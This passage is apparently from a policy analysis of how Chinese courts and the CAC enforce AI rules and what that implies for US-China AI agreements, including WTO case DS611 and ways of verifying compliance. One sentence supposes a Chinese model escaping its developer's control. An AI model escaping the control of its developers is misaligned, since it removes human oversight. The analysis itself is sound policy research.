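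Courts can review evidence from police surveillance in some cases. Someone whom the police fine or briefly detain for a minor offence can sue, and the police then have to prove that their decision was lawful. If they relied on a camera, the Administrative Penalty Law requires that officials have reviewed the equipment, marked it clearly and published its location. A criminal defendant can also dispute a face match at trial. In both situations, though, the judge would decide only whether the evidence was good enough for that case, so the cameras could keep running even if the police lost.

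### Challenging the regulator

A company that the CAC fines can sue, and the CAC would have to prove that the fine was lawful. No judgment from such a case over an AI rule seems to be public. This may be partly because the CAC exerts much of its influence without making a decision that a court can review. A summons to a meeting, for example, may count as non-binding guidance. A company also cannot challenge a general rule directly, so it has to wait for a penalty and contest that.

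Platforms also carry out many of the penalties. The CAC says the accounts it listed in September 2026 were handled under both the law and the platforms' agreements with users. A user who lost an account in the campaign would therefore probably have to sue the platform for breach of contract, as Tang did, even if the platform acted because of pressure from the CAC.

Companies also have a commercial reason not to sue, since a developer that takes the CAC to court over one model will need its approval for the next. This is an inference from the companies' position, and there is no published evidence of a company dropping a suit for that reason.

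Some companies may have complained even though there are no published cases. They can ask a higher authority to reconsider a penalty, settle informally or withdraw a suit before judgment. A court may also refuse to accept a case or decide not to publish its ruling online. Wu and Yang's estimates suggest that courts withheld many administrative cases even in the more open years before 2021.

New disputes may come from regulators' own use of AI. The Beijing development zone has built a system that analyses evidence, drafts documents and suggests penalties, and officials there say it cut the time needed to decide whether to open a case from three hours to five seconds. A company could argue in court that nobody had properly considered its defence, but it would first have to find out how much of the decision the software had made.

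### Military AI and the most capable models

Courts are even less likely to hear disputes over military AI. The Administrative Litigation Law excludes suits over acts of state in areas such as national defence, and the generative AI rules cover only services offered to the public. A supplier could sue over an unpaid contract for military software, but the judge would not have to decide whether the armed forces may use the software. Courts do not publish cases involving state secrets, so outsiders could easily miss any such dispute.

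A civil claimant needs an injury, and even if one of the most capable civilian models could help someone write malware, it causes no injury until someone uses it. China also has no statute that ties extra safety duties to a model's capability, so a worried researcher or competitor would have no right to enforce.

For now, the CAC supervises these risks itself and publishes very little about the results. In its July 2026 statement, the CAC credits Zhipu with checking for conversations that turn harmful over several messages, MiniMax with blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, and DeepSeek with screening its training data for malicious samples. It gives no test results for any of these measures.

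A court would be most likely to examine such precautions after an attack, if a victim sued the developer of the model the attacker used. The victim would have to prove that the developer was at fault and that its model contributed to the harm.

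## What the record implies for international AI agreements

By late 2026, China and the United States had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither had accepted binding limits on the models its companies may train or the weapons its armed forces may use. The evidence about compliance from Chinese judgments and CAC campaigns is therefore relevant mostly to agreements that diplomats have not yet written.

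### Where the diplomacy stands

The May summit in Beijing was probably the first of four meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington in September was the second, and it produced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The passages on the channel do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

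Those details were on the agenda for the next round, due in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, argued that the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. On 12 November the channel was still in development, and the governments also planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

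When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, but he described it in three ways. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to help choose each target, while the third would allow a commander to approve an operation and leave the targets to software.

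The leaders' next meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In an earlier understanding, reached in Lima in 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September visit, called this the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries. A separate dialogue, which opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

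China has also promoted an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty and the organisation as an intergovernmental body headquartered in the city. A treaty that founds an organisation does not by itself oblige its members to test or limit any model. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does contain duties, but China has not joined it, and it does not cover national defence.

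### Three kinds of promise

A government can promise to regulate its companies, to restrain itself, or to limit how capable a model anyone in the country may train. China's domestic record is useful evidence mainly about the first kind of promise.

If a treaty required labelling, China would already have the rules and staff to carry it out. The record shows that China can enforce such a duty, but without an audit of how many services comply, it doesn't show how fully China does so.

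Generalising from labelling to other duties is also risky. The Chinese government has its own reasons to want labels, since they help it control rumours and fraud. It has less reason to tell Washington promptly that a Chinese model has escaped its developer's control, because the report could embarrass a leading company or reveal what the model can do. Safety tests are an intermediate case, because the CAC checks public services before launch, but a laboratory that used a dangerous model only for its own research could fall outside those checks.

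Chinese courts do not hear disputes over military or intelligence uses of AI, so there would be no published judgments whether China kept or broke a promise about those uses. The lack of cases is therefore not evidence of either. China's record under arms control treaties is a better guide to its likely conduct than the Beijing Internet Court's decisions.

China has no record of enforcing limits on the size of training runs because it has no such limits. Its courts have considered whether developers may train on pictures of Ultraman and Medusa, but those cases were about who owned the pictures, not how capable the model became. The government could probably enforce a cap on large companies, because few can afford the chips and electricity for the largest runs. It is harder to tell whether the government would want to, since a cap would conflict with its policy of technological self-reliance,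 and copyright rulings and labelling penalties don't help answer that question.

### How a treaty reaches a Chinese court

The standing committee of China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but the constitution does not specify whether a treaty ranks above an ordinary statute. In practice, which one prevails depends on the kind of case.

Chinese courts apply some treaties directly in private disputes with a foreign element. A passenger injured on an international flight can rely on the Montreal Convention, and a foreign exporter on the UN convention on sales contracts. China Justice Observer's *SPC interprets international treaties practices in Chinese courts* lists trade, shipping, air transport, intellectual property and environmental protection among the fields these treaties cover.

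A judicial interpretation by the Supreme People's Court (SPC, 2023), in effect since 1 January 2024, sets rules for applying treaties in foreign-related civil and commercial cases. In these cases, a treaty generally prevails over a Chinese statute that differs from it, unless China made a reservation to the relevant provision. A court may not apply a treaty in a way that harms China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Du and Yang (2024), in *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People's Court*, note that the SPC presented typical cases along with the interpretation.

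Chinese courts treat agreements that mainly bind governments differently. Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2002 for trade cases against government agencies, judges decide by Chinese law. If that law has two reasonable readings, they choose the one that fits China's treaty obligations. A foreign company cannot win simply by showing that an agency broke a World Trade Organization agreement.

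An AI treaty would probably belong to the second group, because its duties would fall on governments. China would have to turn them into a statute or a CAC rule before a regulator could penalise a company for a breach. A Chinese judge might then use the treaty to interpret an unclear word in the rule, but would be unlikely to let an individual claim rights under the treaty itself.

### A company skips a safety test

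Suppose China and the United States agree to ensure that companies test whether large models can help with cyberattacks before releasing them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adds the test to its filing rules. A Chinese company then skips the test and publishes its model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy.

The company has broken the CAC's rule, but it is less clear that China has broken the treaty. If "ensure" means that no untested model may ever be released, a single release puts China in breach. International lawyers often read such duties more leniently, as requiring a government to make a serious effort. On that reading, China would be in breach only if it had never adopted the rule, or if the CAC learned of the release and did nothing. The drafters could avoid the dispute by stating which meaning they intend.

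The company's engineers would know that they had skipped the test, and the CAC would know if it checked the filing. Americans could download the model and test it themselves. They might find that it writes working malware, but this would not prove that the company had skipped the test, since it could have run the test and released the model anyway. To detect the skipped test, Americans would need the test report, an inspector or an informant. If the company had kept the model for internal use, they could not test the model at all.

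Few people could sue in China:

- The CAC would not need to. It could fine the company or order it to withdraw the service.
- A hospital that lost data in an attack could sue the company. The missing test would help it show carelessness, as the missing complaint channel did in the Guangzhou Ultraman case, but it would still have to prove that the test would have prevented the harm.
- Prosecutors could bring a public interest suit only if a statute let them do so for this kind of harm. The PIPL does for personal data, which a malware test need not involve.
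- The American government could not realistically enforce the treaty in a Chinese court. It would have to complain to China directly or use whatever procedure the treaty provided.

A court could order the company to compensate the hospital and take down the download page, but it could not retrieve copies people had already made. If the CAC had failed to act, an administrative court could in principle order it to perform its duty, though only in a suit by prosecutors or someone with a legal interest in the matter.

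The treaty would therefore depend much more on the CAC than on the courts. A lawsuit would come after an attack, and would help the victim more than it would help the other government.

### The EU, China and the phone patents

Foreign governments obtained an international ruling on the conduct of Chinese courts in one well-documented dispute, WTO case DS611. It concerned standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a phone needs to work on a network such as 5G. Patent owners and phone makers often fight over royalties in several countries at once. In August 2020 the SPC held that Chinese courts could issue anti-suit injunctions forbidding a patent owner to enforce its patents in a foreign court, and could fine the owner 1 million yuan for each day it disobeyed, according to China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU's Loss Regarding China's Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025).

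JD Supra's *EU v China* reports that the European Union started the case on 18 February 2022. The EU had to show that China had a policy of issuing these orders, because no Chinese statute or published regulation required them. It cited five injunctions from the second half of 2020 and the SPC's promotion of such rulings as models for other courts.

The WTO panel accepted that China had a policy on anti-suit injunctions. EU Reporter's *EU appeals panel report in WTO dispute with China on anti-suit injunctions* (2025) explains that the panel traced the policy from SPC guidelines, through political support, to several court judgments. The SPC's typical cases don't bind Chinese judges, but they thus helped prove that the policy was one of the Chinese state.

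A court in Wuhan had ordered the American patent owner InterDigital to stop legal action against the phone maker Xiaomi in India. The panel's transparency findings against China included one for failing to publish that decision, according to the summary in World Trade Scanner (2025). The WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) requires members to publish final judgments of general application or make them available, so the EU could challenge the failure to publish as a separate breach. An AI agreement without a similar clause would give other governments no such claim.

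The panel rejected the EU's main argument that the injunctions themselves violated TRIPS. The EU appealed to arbitrators under an arrangement that both sides had joined after the WTO's appeal body stopped working. The arbitrators largely reversed the panel on 21 July 2025. They held that China's practice broke Articles 1.1 and 28.1 of TRIPS, because a member must not frustrate the way other members protect and enforce patents in their own territory, as Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* explains. The same reasoning could restrict courts in Germany, Britain and the United States.

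Article 1.1 of TRIPS lets each country choose how to carry out the agreement within its own legal system. *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026), from the South Centre, a research body for developing countries, argues that the arbitrators' award departs from the established reading of that article and takes too much freedom from national governments. China might raise the same objection to an AI agreement that required Chinese judges to rule in a particular way.

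China had 90 days to comply with the award. Outsiders can't easily tell what it changed, because the policy was not set out in a statute and left nothing obvious to repeal. Chinese courts could comply by granting no more anti-suit injunctions. But the five in the case all dated from 2020, so a lack of new ones after July 2025 would not prove that the award had caused it. Courts also might not publish any they did grant. In January 2025 the EU had opened a second case, over Chinese courts that set worldwide royalty rates without the patent owner's consent. If courts can pressure foreign patent owners that way, China loses less by giving up anti-suit injunctions.

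DS611 took nearly three and a half years from complaint to award, long enough for several generations of AI models to appear, even though a treaty and a dispute procedure already existed and the complainant was wealthy.

### China's wider record at the WTO

James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu reviewed WTO complaints against China more broadly in *Disciplining China's Trade Practices at the WTO*, a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. They counted 22 completed disputes and found that China had taken some step towards opening its market in all but one, a complaint that was never pursued.

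China's record of taking some step to comply is better than its reputation would suggest, but taking some step is a weak test of compliance. In 2012 a WTO panel ruled against China's restrictions on foreign companies that process card payments. China later changed its rules but did not license the first foreign-branded network, an American Express joint venture, until 2020. By then Chinese payment apps dominated the market. China's compliance therefore looks better in a study that counts the rule change than in one that measures when a foreign card company could do business.

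The trade record also comes from disputes in which somebody was losing money and could see why. American Express, for example, knew it had no licence. If a Chinese laboratory skipped a safety test, no foreign company would necessarily lose a sale, and other governments might never find out. The trade cases are good evidence that China seldom ignores a formal ruling, but little evidence of how it behaves when nobody complains.

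### Checking compliance without the courts

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify an AI agreement without requiring either side to trust the other's judges. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues compared ten of these methods and grouped them by how much the monitored country would have to cooperate. This grouping is also a good way to judge how China might defeat them.

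| Method | What it might reveal | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, energy monitoring | A large undeclared data centre | Nothing |
| Chip accounting | Who holds large numbers of AI chips | Production and sales records, for chips made in China |
| Inspections | What the chips in a declared data centre are doing | Access to the site |
| Monitoring devices on or beside chips | The size of a training run | Consent to install them |
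| Whistleblowers | A hidden project or a skipped test | Protection for informants who stay in China |

The first four would not depend on Chinese courts. Chip accounting looked easiest when nearly all the best chips came from Nvidia and its suppliers, because outsiders could start from sales records, but it becomes harder as China makes its own. Bessent said in November, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries, so a count of chips inside China would miss some of the computing power available to them.

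Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. If 5% of the chips in a data centre had worked on a forbidden run, and inspectors could always recognise those chips, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% had, inspectors would need to sample 299. Either number is manageable in a building with 100,000 chips. However, the calculation covers only the buildings that inspectors know about, so they would also want satellite images to look for others.

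Devices attached to chips would give more continuous information, but each side would suspect the other of using them to spy. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in another of its chips, the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. China would be unlikely to accept a monitoring device it had not helped design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a party trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. The paper acknowledges that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

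Whistleblowers could reveal things that satellites cannot detect, such as a falsified test report, but they are also the most exposed to domestic law. An engineer who told a foreign inspector about a military project could be prosecuted for leaking state secrets, and a judge could not set aside the secrecy rules even if a treaty encouraged reporting. The engineer might need a safe way out of the country. Domestic courts could play a minor role for civilian projects. A treaty could require each side to let employees speak to inspectors, and a court might then protect employees fired for doing so.

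### If the policy changes

People who expect China to keep an AI agreement can point to its working system of filings and reviews. If a treaty required similar measures, China could comply with little extra work. Openly breaking the treaty would mean weakening controls the government wants for its own purposes. A country with no such system could sign the same treaty in good faith and fail to carry it out.

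DS611 also showed how quickly lower courts can adopt the SPC's preferences without any new statute. If China's leaders decided to honour an AI agreement, they could get the courts to follow it within months.

Sceptics can use the same facts, because a government that can direct its regulators and courts towards compliance can also direct them away from it, and nobody inside the country can stop it. The CAC could keep the testing rule in force but approve every filing, or it could leave testing out of the next campaign. No company would object, since testing costs money, and no independent court would examine the decision. Other governments might still see an unchanged rule and a long list of approved models years after the tests had become meaningless.

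The sceptics have the better argument about promises that China's leaders might later regret. China's capacity to enforce matters most when the government still wants the result, as it probably does with labelling and fraud. The leaders would have the strongest reason to withdraw their support for a training cap when a breakthrough seemed close. The other side's ability to detect this early would matter more than the CAC's enforcement record.

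American commitments have a similar weakness. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a boost to innovation and cybersecurity. ThePrint reported that Washington has not released its criteria for reviewing models. It also quoted Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who says the Chinese side has expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

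A company has a better chance of defeating its government in court in the United States than in China. That protects American companies, but it doesn't assure Beijing that Washington will keep a testing rule in place. It might even make the rule harder to keep, because a developer could persuade a judge to strike it down. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He sees an idea that is already American policy as an obstacle.
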